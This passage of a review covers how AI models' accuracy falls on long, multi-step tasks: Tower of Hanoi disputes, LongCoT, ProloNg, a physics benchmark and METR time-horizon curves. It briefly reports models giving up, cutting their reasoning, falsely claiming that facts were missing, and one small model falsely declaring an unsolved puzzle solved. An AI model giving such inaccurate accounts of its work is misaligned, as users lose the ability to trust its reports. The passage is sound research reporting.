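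Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the error can plausibly point. For a task of length c, accuracy is the probability that a chi-squared variable with q degrees of freedom is less than q/(rc²). When q is 2, this simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). If a model with q = 2 gets 99% of tasks right at length 100, the formula gives 68% at length 200 and 25% at length 400, whereas a constant error rate would give 98% and 96%.

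Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts, on eight tasks and three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1). It fitted the results well in almost every case, but failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because that model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt specified a single method, the formula fitted again.

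A good fit is weak evidence for the mechanism, however, because a version in which the noise grows more slowly with length fitted about as well, and Hou and colleagues found that several quite different curves described their data comparably. A second test by Raju and Netrapalli is more convincing. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, which labelled each digit with its place. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. Labels should help if the difficulty is picking out the right digit among many similar ones. But the new prompt also changed the method of multiplication. The same difficulty in picking out the right item would explain why longer lists hurt performance in Zhao's experiments.

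Raju and Netrapalli add that writing out steps is a form of error correction. Each time the model picks a token, it discards any noise too small to change that token. This resembles the restoring stage in von Neumann's machine and has the same limit, since noise large enough to produce the wrong token stays in the text.

Another possibility is that models put less effort into each part of a longer job. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts and combined several unrelated ones in a single prompt. Accuracy fell on most of their datasets, though not on the two that needed little reasoning. Claude Opus 5, the most recent model they tested, was about seven points less accurate on graduate-level science questions when it got ten at once. When such questions were not selected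 for earlier correct answers and came in groups of six, its accuracy fell by less than one point.

The open models wrote less reasoning per question as the number of questions grew, though nobody had told them to and they had plenty of room left in the context window. At the median rate of decline, a question in a group of ten gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. The proportion lost is about the same for all questions, but the loss does the most harm on those that need long reasoning, because less of their reasoning is surplus.

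In Zhao's data, reduced effort may account for errors in a batch of separate questions, but it doesn't seem to explain the errors in a dependent chain. When the chain doubled from 24 to 48 steps, Qwen3-8B wrote more tokens per step (195 instead of 144) but still made more errors on the shared steps. In another version, Zhao wrote every calculation out in full, so that no step depended on an earlier one. Tokens per step then fell from 54 to 48, and accuracy on the shared steps fell by 3.6 points.

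The last group of explanations concerns clutter in the context. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) cites Du and colleagues (2025), who found that added length alone lowers performance, even when the extra text is blank space and the model can still retrieve everything it needs. Serval's own experiment shows that clutter can severely impair one part of a task while barely affecting another. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write the number of records so far, copy a code, add two numbers and report whether the code had appeared before.

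Without interference, the model never lost count in 8,000 steps, but its errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.2% of steps in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The model now lost count in all 20 runs, while its copying and adding stayed about as accurate as before. Adding a list of the codes seen so far reduced the errors on repeated codes, but it also made the model lose count in every run.

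Serval also raised the count by ten at one point. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. This is a simpler problem than self-conditioning, since the model inherits one wrong value and need not make any new mistakes. When Serval put the correct count before every record, the model returned to the right count within two steps. The same reminder also worked against clutter. None of 20 runs lost count with it, compared with 15 of 20 without it. But the reminder came from a program that had the correct count, and an agent that writes its own reminders could write down the wrong one.

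### Without written steps

Writing steps down can let errors into the text, but a model cannot work through a long chain silently instead, because the computation for one token has a fixed depth. Still, the amount that models can do silently has grown quickly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, applies a set of tests from an earlier paper, *Think Fast*, in which models have to answer at once. The tests measure a model's time horizon, which here means how long humans take to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. *Think Fast* had estimated GPT-5.5's horizon at about three minutes and predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

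GPT-6 Astra probably reaches a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, but that estimate depends on a strong assumption. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and the set has few long tasks, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks that would take a person 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. Without the imaginary benchmarks, their best fit on the short-answer tests was two and a half hours, with very wide uncertainty. The horizon for 80% success was only about a minute and a half when the imaginary benchmarks were included.

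The individual tests are easier to interpret. In one, each lookup depends on the answer to the previous one. Astra made no errors on 1,000 of these questions, with chains of up to ten lookups, while GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. Astra scored only 31% on sudoku puzzles. Its score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 points when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 500. These numbers contain no reasoning and add no layers, but they give the model more tokens over which to spread its calculations.

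### From toy tasks to real work

With toy tasks, researchers can check every step automatically, plant an error anywhere and run the same step in a short task and a long one. None of this is easy with a drug synthesis. But toy tasks leave out much of what makes a model useful. Raju and Netrapalli note that models can easily write programs to solve the problems in their tests. A model that cannot add two 300-digit numbers unaided loses little if it has a calculator, so these failures matter mainly where no program can do the step. Even with tools, the model has to choose the right one and pass on the right numbers many times, and it would still fail if it lost count or copied a value from the wrong line.

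The difficulty of a step also depends on the task. GPT-5 could add more than 2,000 small numbers, while the newer GPT-6 Astra got about one step in 20 wrong in Zhao, Guo and colleagues' 16-digit chains. An error rate from either task therefore can't be applied to a laboratory procedure.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on a set of simulated household tasks. These figures are judgements and cover only failed runs, and an agent can repeat a mistake for other reasons, such as a bad plan. But they suggest that the problem is not confined to running sums.

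Real work can also be more forgiving, because a late correction may be good enough, whereas Sinha and colleagues count a run as failed after its first wrong total, even if the model later corrects itself. But it can be less forgiving too, because the remedies that worked best here, restarting from a correct midpoint and giving the model an exact reminder of the current state, both relied on a program that computed the correct answer. Such a program is trivial to write for a running sum, but nobody has one for a half-finished synthesis of a new drug.

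## Tests on long problems where the model must also find the plan

In the previous section's experiments, the model received a plan and only had to carry it out. Schmidt's forecast also requires models to find the right steps, because nobody has a plan for a drug that does not exist yet. Tests that leave the planning to the model range from an old disk puzzle to research calculations in physics, with scores from almost zero to almost perfect.

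### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a set of disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top. The goal is to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

*An Introduction to Discrete Mathematics* (2026) explains that the quickest solution is to move all the smaller disks to the second peg, move the largest disk to the third, and then move the smaller ones on top of it. Solving n disks therefore means solving n − 1 disks twice, plus one move. One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n take 2^n − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, so they make a thousand-step test if a step is one move.

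The Tower of Hanoi is a weak test of planning. The smallest disk moves on every odd-numbered turn, always in the same direction around the pegs. On every even-numbered turn, only one legal move doesn't involve the smallest disk. Anyone who knows this rule can solve the puzzle with any number of disks without thinking ahead, as long as they keep track of where the disks are.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) used the puzzle to argue that reasoning models have a basic flaw. The researchers tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, without tools, on this puzzle and three others. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program replayed every list of moves. An attempt failed if any move broke the rules or the disks did not end up on the third peg. Solutions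 did not have to be the shortest possible.

Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and from nine disks most of them almost never succeeded. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 100, but with twelve, Claude went wrong before move 50. Near the size at which they stopped succeeding, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference, which suggests that the models failed mainly at carrying out the method. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models do not develop a general ability to solve problems.

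The collapse is partly due to the number of moves, which roughly doubles with every extra disk. But at a constant error rate per move, a model that solves five disks 95% of the time would solve eight disks 66% of the time and ten disks 18% of the time, far more often than the models did. Their error rate per move must have risen with the number of disks, as it rose with length in the experiments by Zhao and by Hou and colleagues.

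Raju and Netrapalli offer their formula, in which small errors of attention add up, as an alternative to a "collapse of reasoning". If a model solves the five-disk puzzle 95% of the time, the simple version (with q = 2) predicts about 4% for eight disks, roughly the observed rate. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* criticizes Apple's paper for ignoring mundane explanations in favour of a fancy one, and accumulating noise is a mundane explanation.

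### Which replies to Apple hold up

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen, who credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, made three main objections.

The first was that the models reached their output limit, or stopped early to avoid reaching it. Each move takes about ten tokens, so a full list of moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, which is more than the models could write. Lawsen also quotes an answer, from someone else's repeat of the test, that breaks off "to avoid making this too long".

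The limit cannot explain the failures, because the moves for eight disks take only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit, but argues that the models stopped early because they judged the answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the typical failed attempt contained a wrong move long before its end, at around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks.

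In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give up. They tested six models on puzzles with up to 12 disks and had a panel of language models sort the failures into those where the model abandoned the puzzle, writing that it was too long, and those where it tried and failed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave up in 73% of its failures and DeepSeek-R1 in 66%, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

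So Lawsen's first objection fits the two models that Apple studied most closely, but not some of the others. Apple's team kept only answers in the format it requested, which may have removed many attempts in which a model gave up. That would explain why the team saw so many wrong moves.

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at the Tower of Hanoi even when the length of its answers could not have been the problem. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked it for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had already reached. The model still broke down at around eight disks. Two copies taking turns had trouble with as few as four. They mostly made legal moves but shuffled the disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

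Lawsen's second objection, about another of Apple's puzzles called River Crossing, is correct. In this puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With three seats in the boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple's team had counted the models' answers to those versions as failures. They later dropped those versions and pointed out that the models already failed with three pairs, a version that takes only 11 crossings.

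Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions. It reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat with four seats, which takes nearly 200 crossings, but did worst with four or five pairs and three seats. With four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and take the others across one pair at a time, so the solution repeats a single idea. With three seats, there are few legal ways to proceed, and the solver has to search for one. A short problem can therefore be harder than a long one if its plan is harder to find. *SokoBench* used simplified versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, and found that reasoning models' planning got worse once a solution needed more than 25 moves.

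Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints all 32,767 moves of the solution for 15 disks. They almost always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few attempts to give exact figures. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to measure how well a model reasons by itself.

Both sides are partly right, because they were arguing about different abilities. The program is a correct 32,767-step plan, so it supports the plan reading of Schmidt's forecast. A model that cannot list the moves itself fails the solo reading, unless it is allowed to run the program. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, sided with Apple but conceded that many people also get the eight-disk puzzle wrong. It argued that people invented computers for problems like this.

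The models Igbinedion and colleagues tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, all date from 2025 and still struggled with the larger puzzles. A system covered in a later section got more than a million Tower of Hanoi moves right by treating each move as a separate small task.

### LongCoT

Tower of Hanoi repeats one rule, whereas a recipe for a drug would involve many different kinds of step. Motwani and colleagues built *LongCoT*, which they released in April 2026 and presented at the ICML conference, to test long reasoning of that more varied kind. It has 2,500 problems by experts in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each problem is short and has an answer that a program can check, but solving it takes tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. The leading models can do each step when they get it alone. (*R-Horizon*, which a later section covers, builds similar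 chains out of existing problems.)

Here is a much shorter, invented problem with the same structure:

- A is the number of primes below 30.
- B is the remainder when 7^A is divided by 13.
- C is the number of ways to choose B people from a group of A.
- D is the largest prime factor of C.
- The answer is D × B + A.

There are ten primes below 30, so A is 10. That makes B equal to 4, C equal to 210 and D equal to 7, and the answer is 38. Suppose a model misses the prime 2 and counts nine. Then B becomes 8, C becomes 9, D becomes 3, and the answer is 33. The model did every later step correctly, and you couldn't spot the mistake from 33 alone. The steps also form a network rather than a single line, because A feeds into B, C and the final answer. A model has to keep A available until the end, which may be 100,000 tokens away in a real LongCoT problem.

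At release, GPT-5.2 scored 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. Such low scores are compatible with high accuracy on each step. If a problem had 1,000 equally hard steps, a model would need about 99.8% accuracy on each step to score 9.8%. The scores are now out of date, since OpenAI and Google have released several stronger models.

Giving the same model a computer changes its results. *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, by Zhang and Khattab, tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of 500 problems that are easier than LongCoT's but have the same structure. The model ran as a recursive language model, meaning it could write and run code and hand parts of a problem to further copies of itself.

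| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 with code and copies of itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% |
| All 500 problems | 38.7% | 50.6% |

The gains in chess and logic come partly from solvers, programs that search for the answer mechanically, so these gains are weak evidence that the model can reason for longer. In mathematics and computer science, the model often tried to find an answer by brute force and ran out of time. It also rarely checked whether the copies had solved their parts correctly.

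Zhang and Khattab then had Claude Code read the records of these runs and write tips for avoiding the mistakes. With the tips, the overall score rose to 65.6%. Similar tips did not help GPT-5.2 when it worked alone, so the model apparently needed both the tips and the tools. But the tips explained how LongCoT problems are structured and how to split one up, so the model did not do all the planning itself. The tips also came from runs on the same 500 problems, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

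### ProloNg

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) presents ProloNg, a test of long logical deductions. The model gets facts and rules in the programming language Prolog, in random order, and has to say whether a statement follows from them. For example, suppose Alice may enter a laboratory if she has a pass and has done the safety training, and she has a pass if her manager has approved it. To find out whether she may enter, a solver works backwards from the question until every condition rests on a stated fact. This example has a depth of two, because the longest path from the question to a fact goes through two rules. The test itself uses meaningless names, so general knowledge does not help.

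The depth goes up to 22, and half of the statements at each depth are provable. The researchers make a statement unprovable by changing one fact that its proof needs. Only one rule leads to each conclusion, so a solver never has to choose between routes or backtrack.

The depth of a problem understates the work it takes, because a rule usually has several conditions, each with its own rules and facts. At depth 22 the typical problem is 62,000 tokens long. Even at 20 tokens a line, that is about 3,000 rules and facts, and a complete proof uses most of them. So if each rule or fact counts as a step, these problems have more than a thousand steps, though no chain of dependent rules is longer than 22. An ordinary Prolog program solves the largest of them in half a second.

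All eight models did well on shallow problems, and most were close to guessing beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with the best until depth 12, then fell sharply to near 50% at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 but got only 67% right at depth 20, about what a model would score if it worked out a third of the answers and guessed the rest. In an earlier workshop abstract, *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, Alnegheimish and colleagues wrote that all the models end up no better than chance, which slightly overstates GPT-5.5's decline.

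As the problems grew, most of the models answered "unprovable" more often, whether or not the statement was provable. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave that answer for 97 of the 100 provable statements, and its reasoning included false claims that facts were missing from the text. The Qwen3.5 models more often ran out of tokens before answering. The other models' reasoning stopped getting longer as the problems grew, much as in Apple's test. Most of the models were limited to 64,000 tokens of output, barely enough to copy out one of the largest problems, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues accept that a higher limit might have raised the scores.

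Deeper problems are also longer, so the researchers ran a second test with four open models to separate the effects of depth and length. They kept the text at about 2,600 tokens and asked questions of different depths about it. Accuracy fell from 85.5% at depth 0, where the answer is a single stated fact, to 68% at depth 10. When the text was 133 tokens long, the same models got 99% of the depth-0 questions right. Longer text therefore caused errors even when the models only had to look up one fact, which fits Zhao's finding that longer lists make the same steps harder.

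### Fifty physics calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., October 2026) reported nearly perfect scores on problems that look much harder. The test consists of 50 unpublished calculations collected from theoretical physicists. An expert in the right specialty could do a typical one in about a day or less, but other physicists would take much longer.

One problem asks for the Page time, a turning point in how a black hole gives off information, in a particular setup. The expected solution has four steps:

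- find a paper that solves a similar problem in five dimensions,
- adapt its equations to four dimensions,
- write a program that solves the equations, which misbehave at the end points,
- work out the answer from the results.

Raju had co-written the earlier paper and still needed about a day. The agents got no hints but could write and run programs, and in one version of the test they could also search the web.

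| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost less than three dollars per problem on average. It missed one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved that problem either. Each agent ran only once, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance.

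The weaker agents made some mistakes that an expert would have noticed. On the Page time problem, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. In a set of linked problems, GLM made a sign error near the start that carried through the rest.

### Why the results differ

GPT-6 Astra is newer than the models in the other tests, which surely explains part of the difference. Nobody can tell how much from the scores, because no model was tested on both ProloNg and the physics test, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. With the error rate it had in Zhao, Guo and colleagues' 16-digit chains, GPT-6 Astra could not have done a long numerical calculation by working through each step itself. In the physics test it could write a program for the calculation, which might perform millions of operations without an error.

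Tools therefore change how many steps the model has to get right. Solving the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi by hand takes 1,023 moves, but a program to solve it takes perhaps a dozen lines. ProloNg would be almost trivial for a model that could run Prolog. Chandra and colleagues allowed programs in both versions of their test, so their results do not show how an agent would do without them. Zhang and Khattab's results illustrate that a computer helps only if the model uses it sensibly.

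A physics problem also gives the solver more chances to notice a mistake. An agent can often do a calculation in two ways and compare the results, or it can try a special case with a known answer. If it sets up an equation wrongly, its program may crash or give an absurd result. A ProloNg problem has a single proof, and if the model misreads one fact out of thousands, nothing else in the text conflicts with the misreading.

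The physics test required less planning than its subject matter suggests. Most contributors took a problem from one of their recent papers and changed some details, so much of the solution method had already been published. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems. They add that agents are not good at switching to a related, easier question when the original proves too hard, and that people still have to decide what is worth calculating. For a new drug or material, the literature may contain no similar solution to adapt.

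The physics problems are also short, if a step is as large as the four in the Page time example. A 98% success rate over four such steps implies about 99.5% accuracy per step. At that accuracy, an agent that took 1,000 such steps in a row without checks would get them all right only 0.6% of the time. The estimate is very rough because it rests on one failure in 50, but it shows that a nearly perfect score on day-long problems is still far from reliability over a thousand steps.

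### What a right answer reveals about the steps

All these tests except Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing score only the final answer. A right answer does not prove that the steps were right. In the invented LongCoT problem, a model might work out C as 252 instead of 210. The largest prime factor of 252 is also 7, so the final answer would still be 38.

Correct answers without sound reasoning are much more common on yes-or-no questions, because a model can be right half the time without reading the question. At depth 22 of ProloNg, GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times. The summary of its reasoning identified the missing fact in only 34 of those cases. In 21, the summary listed a different fact as missing, though that fact follows from the text. The other 29 summaries contained only vague reasons or none. OpenAI publishes summaries rather than the full reasoning, so the reasoning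 in some of those 29 cases may have been sound. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reasoning identified the missing fact in only 11% of its correct "unprovable" answers.

A lucky guess is much less likely in the physics test, where the answer is usually a long decimal number or a sequence of whole numbers. But work that reaches the right answer may still contain false claims, and grading only the answer doesn't measure how much of the work behind a wrong one was good. After its early sign error, GLM may have done most of the later steps correctly and got no credit for them.

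A program that replays every move shows where an attempt went wrong. In one example in *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B was given the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 127 moves. Its first 22 moves were correct, but the next put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3, which is illegal. The output continued for another 40 moves and ended at move 63 with a false claim that the puzzle was solved.

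Checking an answer also requires knowing the right one. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model had been right in each case.

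## How agents' success falls as tasks get longer

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 physics problems that take an expert about a day, but that result doesn't show how it would do on a problem that takes a month. To find out how success changes with task length, researchers need tasks of many lengths and a common measure of length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a task takes a person. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

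### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, that a program can score. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. One of the longer tasks, making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours.

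Skilled people made more than 800 attempts at these tasks, which took them 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the average (geometric mean) time of the successful attempts. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. When β is 1, the odds of success are h to t. An agent with a ten-hour horizon has odds of 10 to 1 on a one-hour task, so it succeeds 91% of the time. On a hundred-hour task its odds are 1 to 10, so it succeeds 9% of the time.

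The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. The 80% horizons grew at about the same rate but were four to six times shorter. Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs and found that in 12 of 31 failures, a 2023 version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. So models improved partly by recovering better from mistakes, which the simple p^n rule leaves out.

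An 80% horizon comes from the fitted curve, not from a separate measurement. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, and one agent's results on tasks of all lengths determine both. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) pointed out that better results on very long tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, because they flatten the curve and a flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks.

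### Horizons in late 2026

Progress has sped up since the first results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update with 228 tasks, estimated that horizons doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. Within weeks, the new suite was nearly too easy. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

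On November 20, 2026, METR published results from a suite with much longer tasks. The update's title describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

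One reason is that timing people on long tasks takes a lot of work. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more, and METR used estimates for the rest. The choice of tasks also matters. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed the suite. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

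The trend is much more robust than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data. If METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans are all too high or too low by about as much as people's times differ from one another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

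The results above are for tasks that a program can score. METR's November update also included tasks that need judgment, and the models did worse on those. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI systems and found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

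Horizons on ordinary work inside AI companies may be far shorter too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google had reported for their own work with those that METR's trend would imply for the same models. The implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam had to convert scores on a general capability index into horizons, and the companies' tasks are very different from METR's. Shorter horizons on this work are still plausible, because Kwa and colleagues had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks of the same length. They also found that success was improving about as fast on messier tasks as on less messy ones. If that still holds, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a lag of a year and a half at the current pace.

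### A half-life for agents

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, offers a simple explanation for METR's results. Ord suggested that an agent that has not yet failed has a roughly constant chance of failing, called its hazard rate, in each further minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. The agent's 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks and an eighth of three-day tasks.

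This is the p^n rule with task length measured in human minutes instead of steps. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that a task consists of many parts, that failing any one part means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He stressed that the data only suggested this.

If the hazard rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. In METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon (15 minutes compared with 59), which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon across models, rather than about three times. People's results deviated even more from a constant hazard rate. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant rate would give them about a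 0.4% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, called a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success is

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The shape k determines how the hazard rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1, as in Ord's model. It rises if k is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. Zhao reports that Hamilton found k to be between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. If k is 0.6, an agent's hazard rate ten hours into a task is 40% of what it was after one hour.

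In February Ord changed his mind, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was convinced because every model had a shape significantly below 1. The better fit alone was not enough, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. The shape had also changed little as models improved, which suggests that newer models fail less often at every stage of a task but follow the same pattern.

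The choice of curve matters most when users need high reliability. Three curves give these predictions for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| | Constant hazard rate | Weibull curve, shape 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 90% horizon | 91 minutes | 26 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 6 minutes |
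| Success on a 100-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |

With a falling hazard rate, an agent does better on very long tasks and worse on short ones than it would with a constant rate. Under the Weibull curve, the agent is about 60 times as likely to complete a 100-hour task as under a constant hazard rate, but it is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person half a minute or less. This 99% horizon varies a lot even within Hamilton's range of shape values, since a shape of 0.9 would make it five and a half minutes.

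If the 50% horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, and the curve's shape stays the same, agents would reach 99% reliability on week-long tasks in late 2028 under a constant hazard rate, or in late 2029 under the Weibull curve. Schmidt's deadline of May 2029 falls between these dates.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

Ord reports that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but in his comparison METR's curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He still slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and he concludes that the 99% horizon is "deeply uncertain".

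The two curves are similar in the middle, where most of the information is, and differ at the ends. In the example above, they predict 99% and 99.9% success on a half-minute task. An agent that tried 300 different tasks of that length would on average fail at three if the first curve were right and at 0.3 if the second were. METR's whole suite had 228 tasks, spread over all lengths. Running the same few tasks repeatedly wouldn't help much to tell the curves apart, because the question is how many different tasks the agent fails at.

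The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If the scoring program rejects correct answers on one task in 50, no agent can reach 99%. METR gives both reasons for not publishing 99% horizons. It expects them to grow at about the same pace as the others. That may be right, but we still wouldn't know how long they are now.

METR's very short tasks are also a different kind of work. The original suite included 66 tasks of up to 30 seconds, each a single step such as the question about file names. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates jumped between these and the tasks that took more than a minute. An agent's success rate on the very short tasks is therefore weak evidence of whether it could do a half-minute piece of a larger project 99% of the time.

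### A falling hazard rate or a mixture of tasks

The shape of 0.37 for people can't describe how an individual skilled programmer works, because someone with that shape and a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of 0.4 seconds. It is easier to understand as an average over people of different ability and tasks of different difficulty. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, noting that if some tasks are easier per minute than others, averaging over them makes the hazard rate seem to fall even if it is constant on every task.

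Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half of the tasks and one hour on the other half, and its hazard rate stays constant during each task.

| Length of task | Average success of this agent | A constant hazard rate on all tasks, matched at one hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 73% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 59% | 54% |
| 4 hours | 47% | 29% |
| 8 hours | 38% | 8% |

The agent fails at almost all the hard tasks within a few hours, so nearly all its successes at eight hours are on easy ones. Someone who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it works.

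Zhao proved in November 2026 that this problem is general. A mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can produce METR's curve whenever β is at most 1, or equivalently, whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. In the original results, the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon, which meets that condition. Tasks on which the hazard rate rises can also produce the same curve. Hamilton's result is therefore a sound description of the average, but measuring the curve more precisely could not show whether an agent's hazard rate falls during a task.

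Under both explanations, a run that is still on track after ten hours is more likely to survive the next hour than a new run, either because the agent has become less likely to fail or because the task has turned out to be easy. The explanations differ on what happens if a fresh copy of the agent takes over the remaining work. The fresh copy starts again at the high initial hazard rate if that rate falls during a run, but the handover does no harm if tasks only differ in difficulty. In Zhao's arithmetic experiments, a fresh start helped.

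### What repeated runs and checkpoints add

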